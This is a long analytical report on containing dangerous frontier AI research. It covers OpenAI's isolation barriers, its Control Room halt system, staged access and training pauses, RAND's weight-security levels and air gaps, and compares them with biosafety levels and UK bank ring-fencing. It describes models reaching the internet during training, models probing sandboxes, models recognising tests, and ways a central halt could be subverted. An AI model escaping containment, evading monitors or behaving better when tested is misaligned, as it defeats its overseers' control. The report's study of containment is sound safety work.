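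OpenAI gave three reasons for being strictest at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them at a scale that customers do not, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And during training, models take enormous numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. The company also accepted that it cannot yet rely on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm on its own. The model's behaviour in September supported that view, since 北京商报 reported that training already penalised behaviour of that kind.

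Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers so that staff can repair weaknesses. This is much better than trusting a diagram of the network, but it only tests the barriers against existing models. A new model that is much better at hacking could find a route that its predecessors missed, and the barriers would not really be tested against it until the first days of its training.

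### Stopping a job

Researchers who isolate an experiment still need a way to stop it if the isolation fails. OpenAI built a system for this called Control Room, which tracks every job in its research infrastructure that runs a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop is built into the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include one in their own program. If Control Room itself goes down, the models stop producing output.

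The 35-second delay occurs because the system briefly stores permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. It is already far shorter than the previous two and a half hours. But the delay is measured from the decision to stop a job. If a person first spends an hour working out whether an alert is real, that adds far more time than eliminating the 35 seconds would save. OpenAI therefore also has the system stop a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

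Control Room is also a shared system, connected to every research workload. Shutting everything off when Control Room fails protects against an outage, but it would not obviously protect against an attacker, human or AI, who took control of the system and left it running. A central halt is probably still worth having, since the alternative is to rely on hundreds of research programs to include their own, but it needs stronger protection than the jobs it can stop.

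### Where the isolation ends

OpenAI's design separates stages in a model's life rather than confining particular experiments to one team. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards. The company says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that OpenAI relies on most |
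|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated research systems, with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

The largest change comes when a model moves from research to staff use. After months behind three barriers, it gains access to the code and infrastructure that OpenAI runs on, presumably including some of the systems that maintain those barriers. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

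Before employees get access to a model, the company requires staff to test whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and to replay records of past programming work to see how it would behave in ordinary use. Staff also test how easy the model is to monitor, because a model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch. Once employees have access, the company monitors everything the model does and applies the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it applies to public use. Employees who use its coding tool must by default let an automatic reviewer check actions that might be dangerous.

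These measures are sensible, but they are not containment. A model that passed the review with a hidden tendency the tests missed would still have that tendency when it left isolation. The case for a separate research environment therefore depends heavily on how good the review is.

OpenAI has started to formalise the argument needed for such a decision. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The aim is a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a particular activity is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that it could yet match those industries' rigour, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

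### What isolation cost OpenAI

In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This was the first time it had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune (2026), although the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. From 20 September to 1 October, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

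The two add up to about 25 days, but the full delay was longer. In mid-August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers carried out smaller runs to check the safeguards. Many Astra workloads had also stopped, each until engineers moved it to an environment that met the new standard. After September, OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more measures to correct the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

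The pauses also stopped safety research, since researchers need to run a dangerous model to study how it behaves. OpenAI reasonably moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. But if an isolated environment has too little computing power or job approvals take too long, the experiments meant to find problems will wait while the company decides what to do with the model.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run it (inference), though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

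eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a 20% increase in overhead during development, which would squeeze profits and make it harder for new companies to compete. That overstates the cost. The 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, so its share of the total development budget must be smaller. eWeek also expects the pause in frontier training to lengthen the wait for new AI agents. That point is stronger, because a rival that does not pause can gain weeks.

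According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that a pause was unnecessary as long as its existing measures worked, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. But by late September, Anthropic had frozen the configuration of some of its training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

None of this reached customers directly. ChatGPT and OpenAI's interface for developers kept running through the September pause, which suggests that a company can shut down its most dangerous research and keep its business running, at least for a week or two.

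### RAND's five levels

OpenAI's controls mostly aim to keep a model in. The best-known standard for separate AI infrastructure aims to keep thieves out. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues set it out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, which defines each of five security levels by the attackers whom a company could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
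3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups;
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The later RAND study of know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues uses the same scale. Its top level restricts what people know and whom they may talk to, while the top level for weights mainly concerns machines. Nevo and colleagues would keep the weights on completely isolated networks, including for training and research. They also want hardware that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored.

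The speed limit works because weights are large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only connection out carries 100 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 words of text. An attacker who controlled that connection completely would need almost four months to copy the weights. Researchers could still read the model's answers without noticing the limit.

But a slow connection would do little to contain a model that tried to act on the outside world, because an instruction to another computer can be very short. The speed limit helps mainly with theft, while the isolated network helps with both theft and containment. A company that adopts RAND's top level therefore cannot assume that it has also solved containment.

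Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need years of investment, and probably help from national security agencies, to reach RAND's top security level. Some of the hardware it requires did not exist in a usable form when they wrote. A company that wanted to isolate dangerous experiments in 2026 could not have bought that level of security from a supplier.

### The case for an air gap

In October 2026, about 400 researchers signed a letter asking for air gaps, which are simpler than most of what OpenAI has built. If no cable or radio link connects the experiment to the outside, a wrong setting cannot open a connection. The incidents at OpenAI, and those at the outside organisations testing Anthropic's and Meta's models, all involved a connection that somebody believed was closed.

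A company can cut off a training cluster's live internet access without an air gap. It blocks the cluster at its network perimeter but leaves the physical link in place, so staff can send in work and collect results. This is much stronger than a sandbox alone, and OpenAI now has several barriers, whereas one mistake used to be enough for containment to fail. The remaining risk is that several of these barriers share an undiscovered weakness.

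Anthropic's default rules for outside cyber evaluators isolate the test environment except for one connection, to Anthropic's own interface. The evaluator's computers need that connection to send requests to the model, which runs on Anthropic's machines. A true air gap would require Anthropic either to bring the evaluator inside or to hand over the weights. Handing over the weights would contain the test better, but it would also create another copy that could be stolen.

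An air-gapped laboratory would also need its own monitors and halt system, because central ones could not reach it. Staff would have to work on site, carrying in every software update and carrying out every result, and each transfer could bring in something harmful or take out something secret. A company could probably manage this for a few evaluations on a small cluster. Frontier training involves far larger clusters and many teams, so the lost productivity would be severe. September's failure happened in training, so an air gap around evaluations alone would not have affected it.

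Critics of isolation also worry that isolated experiments are unrealistic. Researchers want to know what a model could do on the real internet, such as whether it could open an account with a cloud provider and pay for computing power. A copy of the web stored inside the laboratory goes out of date and cannot reply like a live service. Models may notice the difference, and a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

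This objection is serious for tests of what a model would choose to do, but weaker for tests of what it can do. To test whether a model can break into a company network, evaluators can build a full one inside an isolated cluster, with real software and real flaws, and they lose little by leaving out the rest of the internet. For tests of behaviour, AISI's method of having a second AI model make up the responses avoids harm to outsiders, but the responses are only as convincing as that model can make them.

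OpenAI's decision in October is some evidence against the productivity objection. The company trains models to search for information, which is among the hardest kinds of training to do offline, yet it concluded that it could do its frontier training without a live internet connection. It reached that conclusion only after two incidents and two pauses, and the models regain internet access when its staff start to use them.

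## What do biosafety levels show about containing dangerous research?

Biologists have matched containment to danger for decades, with precautions that depend on both the organism and what a researcher does with it. The standard American manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The manual, which first appeared in 1984, is advisory and states that no single document could cover every combination of risk and precaution. It recommends that each laboratory assess its own experiments and choose one of four biosafety levels.

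### How the four levels work

The assessment starts with the agent, meaning the organism or toxin. Staff consider how easily it infects people, how ill it makes them, whether it spreads through the air and whether a treatment exists. They then look at the procedure, because growing litres of a bacterium exposes people far more than smearing a drop on a plate. For anthrax, the manual recommends BSL-2 for ordinary diagnostic samples and BSL-3 for large quantities or for work likely to put spores into the air. The same organism can therefore need different biosafety levels for different work. A separate scale of risk groups, also numbered from 1 to 4, rates the organism itself.

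Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical agents | Practices and equipment added | Building features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, lab coats, no food | A sink and a door |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and ventilated safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or droplets | Self-closing doors and a way to sterilise waste |
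| BSL-3 | The bacteria that cause plague and tuberculosis | Safety cabinets for all open work, and respirators where the risk assessment calls for them | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, surfaces that staff can seal and disinfect |
| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets with built-in gloves | A separate building or isolated zone, filtered exhaust air, treatment of all liquid waste |

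Institutions can also mix levels. The University of Washington's guide, *Biological Safety*, has a category for BSL-2 rooms with BSL-3 practices. The university's biosafety committee assigns it to work such as putting cancer-promoting genes into certain viruses. The university does no BSL-4 work.

A BSL-3 laboratory is usually a suite of rooms inside an ordinary university, hospital or company, and its staff work for the same employer as their neighbours in the building. Such laboratories are common. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 1,362 in the United States in 2008, compared with 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide a few years later. The four biosafety levels isolate rooms and procedures and restrict who may enter, but they don't require a separate legal entity. They also do little to restrict information, since biologists ordinarily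 publish what they learn in these laboratories.

Biosafety rules split responsibility for an experiment among people with different interests. The principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory, proposes the experiment, assesses its risks and trains the staff. A biosafety officer, who works for the institution but not for the laboratory, inspects it. An institutional biosafety committee then approves or refuses the work. The University of Alabama's *Project Registration*, for example, requires approval before any work begins. The committee there needs an inspection from the past year and a risk report from the biosafety officer, and the investigator, students and staff must all have finished their safety training.

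The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, requires institutions that take its money for genetic engineering research to have at least two outside members on their biosafety committees. Most members still work for the institution that wants the research done, and the committee's authority can end when a laboratory passes work to a partner elsewhere. But the committee doesn't report to the investigators, who cannot approve their own experiments. A frontier AI developer could copy this arrangement without setting up a separate company.

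### What the accident record can support

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) provide the most useful count of laboratory accidents. They searched medical journals, two biosafety databases and an online disease-alert service for reports in English, Chinese and German. They counted infections that people caught through laboratory work separately from escapes, in which a pathogen got past a containment barrier.

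The reports described 309 infections, eight of them fatal, with 51 different pathogens. They also described 16 escapes, 12 of which reached the world outside the laboratory. Procedural errors, which include poor training, the wrong protective equipment and mishandled samples, caused 69% of the infections and ten of the escapes. Only one escape had an engineering cause, and the reports gave no cause for the other five.

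About 81% of the infections involved organisms from risk group 2, and only 1% involved risk group 4. Far fewer people work with the most dangerous organisms, which Blacksell and colleagues suggest explains part of the difference, so it may not all be due to stricter containment. The largest outbreak, of 109 *Salmonella* infections across 38 US states, affected students in teaching laboratories, employees of clinical laboratories, and some children who lived with them.

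The escapes follow a different pattern, with 12 of the 16 involving risk group 3 pathogens. High containment does not always prevent escapes, either. Three laboratories in Asia let the SARS virus out in 2003 and 2004, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* classes the one in Taiwan as BSL-4. Blacksell and colleagues record that the three escapes exposed 905 people, 13 of whom caught the disease.

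Averages are a poor guide to accidents like these. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria, which infected 10,528 people. That accident accounts for more than 99% of the human cases in the list of escapes.

Under-reporting makes the totals even harder to interpret. The United States has 238 of the 309 infections, probably because people there investigate and publish more of them rather than because its laboratories are more dangerous. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada in more than two decades, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine in six years. Most of those nine people were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so inexperience cannot explain all such accidents.

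A wider search can change the total number of infections found as much as a change in safety would. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many, which three extra years can hardly explain. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that none of the earlier lists is complete, partly because they rely on self-reported cases.

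Compulsory reports give a better picture. US law requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to report releases, and the CDC received 639 such reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none of those infections was fatal or spread to another person. About 10,600 people had approved access to these agents in 2010. If that number held throughout the seven years, the rate was about one infection per 6,800 person-years of work. This estimate is crude, but the worldwide lists don't allow even a crude one because they don't record how much work went on without an accident.

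These records can therefore show how containment fails, but not how much safer the same work is at BSL-3 than at BSL-2. AI developers could keep better records because computers can log every run. Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, while biologists usually have no such total to compare their accidents against. For AI-assisted biology, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry that would include near misses as well as accidents.

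### Pirbright, 2007: shared drains

On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, on a farm in Surrey. Tests identified a 1960s strain that no longer circulated among animals but was being used in laboratories a few miles away at Pirbright. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health studied it there in small amounts, and Merial, a private company on the same site, grew it in far larger volumes to make vaccine.

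Both organisations treated their liquid waste, then sent it through shared pipes to a final treatment plant. The first treatment could leave some virus alive, so the pipes also had to contain it. Blacksell and colleagues attribute the escape to old, damaged pipes. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated in 2007. It concluded that virus had probably leaked into the soil after heavy rain, and that construction vehicles had probably carried contaminated mud off the site. The disease reached eight farms.

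The institute owned the drains, so it was formally responsible for repairing them. But most of the virus going into them probably came from Merial, a separate business. The government's environment department licensed and inspected the site, and was also one of the institute's main customers. An independent review led by the biologist Brian Spratt found that people had worried about the drains for several years. The institute, Merial and the department had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money.

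Pirbright counts as the one engineering failure among the 16 escapes, but the cracked pipes went unrepaired for so long because of how the organisations divided the costs. Splitting the site between separate legal entities did not keep the virus in, and it meant they had to negotiate the repair. OpenAI's containment failure in July 2026 also involved a shared service, but one company owned everything and could remove the service once it understood the problem. If a developer moved dangerous experiments into a subsidiary that rented computers and networks from its parent, the two companies would need to agree in advance who inspects the shared parts, who pays for repairs and who can shut them down.

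After a review by Sir Bill Callaghan, Britain also moved inspection of laboratories that handle dangerous animal pathogens from the environment department to the Health and Safety Executive, which was not a customer of the laboratories.

### The CDC, 2014: anthrax that was supposed to be dead

The second case happened at the CDC in Atlanta, the agency that publishes the biosafety manual. On 5 June 2014, scientists in a BSL-3 laboratory there prepared extracts of several dangerous bacteria, including anthrax. Colleagues in less strict laboratories wanted to test whether a machine could identify such bacteria quickly. Those laboratories were not equipped for live anthrax, so the BSL-3 staff had to kill it first.

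They used a chemical treatment that had not been shown to work on anthrax, whose spores are unusually tough. To check the result, they put some of the treated material on a plate. They saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the extracts to BSL-2 laboratories. The plate stayed in an incubator, and on 13 June a staff member noticed that bacteria had grown on it.

Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax, and many took antibiotics as a precaution. None fell ill. In its own report, published that July, the CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed and approved. The scientists had also used a strain that causes disease when a harmless one would have worked.

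The BSL-3 laboratory's doors, cabinets and airflow worked as intended, but staff carried live anthrax out because a test had wrongly indicated that it was dead. The other two anthrax escapes on Blacksell's list were similar. A British government laboratory posted live anthrax by accident in 2012, and the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground shipped live anthrax in 2015 after failing to kill all of it. *Science* reported in 2004 that the SARS escape in Beijing had also begun with supposedly inactivated virus, which researchers had taken from a laboratory with strict containment to an ordinary one.

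The manual now covers this step more fully. ABSA's *BMBL 6 Summary of Changes* (2022) lists an appendix on inactivation and on verifying that it has worked. According to training material from Michigan State University, the manual's guidance on taking live organisms out of containment, once limited to BSL-4, now also covers BSL-3.

OpenAI faces the same kind of decision when it moves a model from isolated research systems to use by its staff. Its safety review serves the same purpose as the CDC's test plate, and the company has to decide how long to observe the model and which results would count as signs of danger. Testing a model is harder in one respect because, unlike a spore, a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. The CDC's experience suggests treating the exit from isolation as a separate hazardous procedure, with a written plan and approval from someone outside the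 team that wants the model. It also supports using a weaker model wherever one would answer the research question.

### How Anthropic borrowed the levels

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels.

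ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or passed half of a set of tests related to replicating itself. Anthropic would then need security that made theft unlikely by anyone but a state, and expensive even for a state. It promised to pause training if a model's abilities advanced faster than its containment measures. It left ASL-4 and above undefined but committed to defining each level before training models at the level below.

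Anthropic adopted the graded structure of biosafety levels, but applied its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to models instead of rooms. In a university, the same researcher can do BSL-1 work in the morning and BSL-3 work in the afternoon, in different rooms with different precautions. The ASL precautions mainly concerned how the company stored a model's weights and what it allowed users to do. The company planned to compartmentalise information about training techniques at ASL-3, but the levels never required it to put its most dangerous experiments in a separate unit.

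In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using self-replication as an automatic trigger for ASL-3 and made it a prompt for further testing, because it decided the abilities it had first described did not justify the stricter safeguards. It put ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and stopped trying to define the higher levels. Anthropic (2026) explained that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished.

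Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and was still the newest version Anthropic listed in December. It keeps the term ASL for protections already in place. For future models, Anthropic considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and instead describes what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers its security should stop. The policy recommends internal compartmentalisation for the whole industry as models become more dangerous, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all of its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

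In one way this brings Anthropic closer to real biosafety practice, which starts from an assessment of the particular experiment. But biologists also have the list of safeguards for each level, so an inspector can see whether a BSL-3 laboratory has two sets of doors, and a laboratory without them has to explain why. An inspector can check much less in a written argument, particularly if the evidence is confidential.

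In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) took even less from biosafety levels. They proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels for the biological data used to train AI models, and note that only the naming is borrowed and the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

### Does the analogy hold?

The most obvious difference between pathogens and AI models is copying. A laboratory can keep a pathogen in one freezer, while a developer needs copies of its best model on many machines. A thief can take a perfect copy without removing the original, and the developer can't then contain the model by destroying its own copies.

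Biologists have a version of this problem too. A virus copies itself inside anyone it infects, whereas stolen weights cannot be used without expensive chips. Biologists also lose track of samples. In 2014, staff of the US Food and Drug Administration found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage while moving out of a laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus. Containment can still work for things that are easy to copy if it covers the copies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose having researchers bring their code to a secure computing environment, releasing only results that someone has checked, and forbidding researchers to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. A frontier developer would likewise have to guard every copy of the weights, including those outside the isolated laboratory.

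A leaked model may also be harder to detect than an escaped pathogen. An escaped pathogen makes people or animals ill, and its genes can reveal where it came from, as they did at Pirbright. An attacker could run a copied model privately for months with no outward sign of the leak.

But illness is a late and unreliable sign that containment has failed. Blacksell and colleagues warn that doctors may be unable to distinguish a laboratory infection from one caught elsewhere, especially if the disease is already common. Network monitors can be much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected its model's behaviour within 15 minutes, although the job kept running for hours. In July, when the company was monitoring less, it had taken more than two weeks to discover the attack on Hugging Face. AI research could be easier to contain than biology in this respect, but only if the developer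 monitors every run and somebody can act on the alerts.

A more basic difficulty is that biologists usually know which pathogen they are handling, such as Ebola, and can look up its risks beforehand, whereas AI developers run dangerous-capability tests because they don't know what a new model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its higher AI safety levels described systems nobody had built. Testing doesn't always settle the question. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

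Biologists also receive samples they cannot identify, and good practice is to start with precautions that may be stricter than necessary and relax them later. A developer could likewise assume that each new model is at least somewhat more dangerous than the last and keep it isolated until tests suggest otherwise. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training is close to this approach. The approach answers the objection, but it imposes a burden that few biology laboratories face, because the strictest precautions then cover the company's main work instead of a few unusual experiments.

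The most serious problem with the comparison is that a model trained to find weaknesses in software may find one in its own sandbox. A virus does not search for a way out, so a filter that stops it this year will stop it next year, and engineers can test the filter once and then maintain it. As with OpenAI's barriers, testing a sandbox against today's model is weak evidence that it will contain a later one.

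Laboratories have some experience of intelligent adversaries, because their own staff can misuse the agents they handle. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, so a containment system built only for accidents would have missed one of the worst cases. Laboratories now vet staff who handle the most dangerous agents and keep inventories of their stocks. A model, unlike a pathogen, might deliberately try to defeat its containment. An air gap works however good the model is at hacking, although the model might still influence the people who carry its results out. This is a good reason to prefer physical barriers to software ones for the most capable models and to keep testing any software barriers that remain, but not to abandon graded containment.

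Frontier developers also lack the outside inspector that many biology laboratories have. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated member of staff make the final judgement on the company's risk reports, and they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only in some cases. Each year an outside organisation reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for a full review at other times. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to stop an experiment.

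Biosafety oversight differs less from AI oversight than it first appears. The CDC manual is only advisory, most committee members work for the institution they oversee, and an official inspector did not get Pirbright's pipes replaced. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers are stricter than the arrangement at Pirbright, since they exclude any organisation with a financial interest in the company. But US laboratories that hold the most tightly regulated pathogens need official registration and face government inspections, and they can lose permission to continue. The Department of Agriculture inspected the CDC's laboratories so that the CDC would not be inspecting itself. A developer could hire outside inspectors for its isolated unit now, but they could close it only if their contract allowed it or a government gave them that power by law.

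## What has ring-fencing achieved in banking and utilities?

The evidence on legal separation comes mainly from banks and utilities, because biosafety levels don't require a separate company. Two American utilities kept operating while their parent companies went bankrupt. Britain's ring-fenced banks have not yet faced such a severe test.

### How Britain separated its banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had let their assets grow to about forty times their equity, which is what the owners would have left after the bank paid its debts. A 2.5% fall in the value of those assets could therefore wipe the owners out. The British government rescued several banks because it feared that bankruptcy would cut people off from their deposits and payments. In 2010 it asked a commission chaired by the economist John Vickers how to make such rescues less likely.

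The Independent Commission on Banking's *Final Report* (2011) recommended a ring-fence for three reasons. It would make a failing bank easier to deal with and protect everyday banking from trouble elsewhere in the financial system. It would also weaken the expectation of a government rescue, which encourages banks to take risks. The commission divided a bank's activities as follows:

- Deposits and overdrafts for individuals and small businesses had to go inside the fence.
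- Trading, most derivatives, most lending to other financial firms, and services to customers outside the European Economic Area had to stay outside.
- Lending to large companies outside finance could go on either side.

The retail bank would still belong to its group but would have to be able to stand alone. The commission wanted it to hold equity of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The international minimum was 7%. The retail bank would deal with the rest of the group as if with an unrelated company. Independent directors would normally hold a majority on its board, and one of them would chair it.

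Some critics wanted banks to split up completely. The commission answered that this would cost more and would prevent a healthy trading arm from rescuing a troubled retail bank. It therefore allowed the group to put new capital into the retail bank but restricted what could flow the other way.

Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act in 2013, and the ring-fencing rules took full effect on 1 January 2019. They applied to groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits, mostly from individuals and small businesses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, enforces them.

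The Act also required an independent review, led by Keith Skeoch, a former investment executive. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022) explains that a parent company can still give its retail bank instructions. The retail bank's board normally follows them but must refuse any that would break the ring-fencing rules. If a group undermines the fence, regulators can force it to split into separately owned banks, a threat known as "electrifying" the fence. The review found no evidence that banks were trying to get around the rules. By March 2021 the PRA had recorded only minor breaches and had taken no enforcement action.

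### What the fence does to losses

Suppose a retail arm and a trading arm each have assets of 200 and equity of 10, so each owes 190. As one company, they have equity of 20 to absorb losses from either side, but if they are ring-fenced from each other, each has only its own 10.

| Trading loss | Unified group | Trading arm under a ring-fence | Retail arm under a ring-fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Survives with equity of 5 | Fails, owing 5 more than it owns | Keeps its equity of 10 |
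| 25 | Fails, owing 5 more than it owns | Fails, owing 15 more than it owns | Keeps its equity of 10 |

The fence saves the retail bank only if the trading loss exceeds 20, as it does with a loss of 25. With a loss of 15, the fence causes a failure that would not otherwise have happened.

After a loss of 25, the trading arm's creditors are short by 15 instead of 5 because they can't draw on the retail arm's equity. Schwarcz described this shift of losses onto creditors, and Britain chose it deliberately. Unlike ordinary depositors, professional lenders can judge the trading arm's risks and charge for them.

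The result also depends on which side loses the money. If the retail arm loses 15 on mortgages, the unified group again survives with equity of 5, but the fenced retail arm fails unless the rest of the group puts in more than 5. This is a realistic danger, since the Skeoch review points out that HBOS, Northern Rock and two other British lenders that failed in the crisis did no investment banking. Royal Bank of Scotland did a great deal of it, but between 2007 and 2010 it lost more on loans (about £32 billion) than on credit trading (about £18 billion).

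The example also works only if the authorities can let the trading arm fail. The Bank of England told the Skeoch review that they probably could not, because the companies outside the ring-fence also provide services that the economy needs, such as processing payments and lending to large businesses. Even if the ring-fence protected depositors, the government could still have to choose between a rescue and serious economic damage.

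Britain now relies mainly on its resolution regime to avoid that choice, a set of legal powers that lets the Bank of England keep a failing bank running while its investors bear the losses. The Bank of England can cancel the failing bank's shares and turn some of its debts into new equity, which is known as a bail-in. These powers cover the whole banking group, inside and outside the ring-fence.

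### The evidence since 2019

The Skeoch review concluded that ring-fencing had helped to make large retail banks safer. They held plenty of capital and cash, and supervisors found them easier to understand because their business was simpler and they reported their finances separately. But other reforms had also raised capital across the industry, so the review could not determine how much of the improvement came from ring-fencing. It found no such benefit for banks that did hardly any trading, since they had almost nothing to separate.

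Ring-fencing did much less to end the expectation that the government would rescue banks. The Bank of England estimated that this expectation was worth about £45 billion to UK bank shareholders in 2010 and less than £5 billion by the end of 2016. Most of the fall therefore came before the ring-fencing rules took effect, although investors knew they were coming. The Skeoch review and the credit rating agencies it consulted credited the resolution regime for the fall.

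Lenders seem to value ring-fencing. *The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamtu and Thanassoulis, 2026) used confidential data on repos, which are short-term loans secured on assets such as government bonds. It found that investors charged ring-fenced groups lower rates, and that the advantage grew when markets were under stress. An earlier version of the paper (2022) traced the effect to the retail subsidiary, found no meaningful harm to the rest of the group, and reported that the groups took less risk after ring-fencing. The rates reflect lenders' beliefs about a bank's safety, which may partly rest on an expectation that the government would never let a ring-fenced bank fail.

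Other kinds of funding became more expensive outside the fence. The trading arms lost access to most retail deposits, which HM Treasury, citing research, says cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale borrowing from 2010 to 2019. The Skeoch review found signs that the trading arms' funding costs had risen, as the Vickers Commission had predicted. This is consistent with the repo results, because a trading arm can pay the same rate on each secured loan and still pay more overall without cheap deposits.

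The retail banks had to use those deposits somewhere, and they used many of them for mortgages. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2020) found that this made borrowing cheaper for households. But *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2021) found that it also made the mortgage market more concentrated and led smaller competitors to take more risk.

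The Skeoch review disagreed about the size of these effects. It found that the ring-fenced banks' share of the mortgage market stayed close to 69% in the three years to mid-2020, and judged that the fence had at most a minor effect on mortgage pricing. But a steady market share doesn't show what would have happened without the fence, which Chavaz and Elliott tried to estimate. The review's figures also show that smaller lenders moved towards borrowers with small deposits after 2019 while the ring-fenced banks did not, though it suggested that capital rules might explain the difference.

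In both accounts, the retail banks are heavily exposed to the UK housing market. UK mortgages make up more than 80% of their lending, so a housing crash would threaten the banks that ring-fencing protects.

The banks told the Skeoch review that they had spent about £2.9 billion setting up the ring-fence and were spending £1.5 billion a year to run it. The rules also caused problems for some customers. Many banks were stricter than the rules required because they had to report even trivial breaches, and one small business lost access to a basic savings account because the rules classed it as a financial institution.

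*Ring-fencing in financial networks* (Bardoscia and Pang, 2023) models how trouble spreads through loans between banks. In the model, ring-fenced banks are insulated because they cannot be exposed to other financial institutions. This supports the logic of the rule, but the result comes from a model rather than an actual crisis.

Ring-fencing came closest to a real test in Switzerland. Credit Suisse had moved its domestic business into a separate subsidiary designed to survive if the rest of the group became insolvent. The Skeoch review described this arrangement in 2022 as somewhat like a ring-fence. When the bank came close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy the whole group, with government guarantees and central bank loans, rather than separate the domestic subsidiary and let the rest fail.

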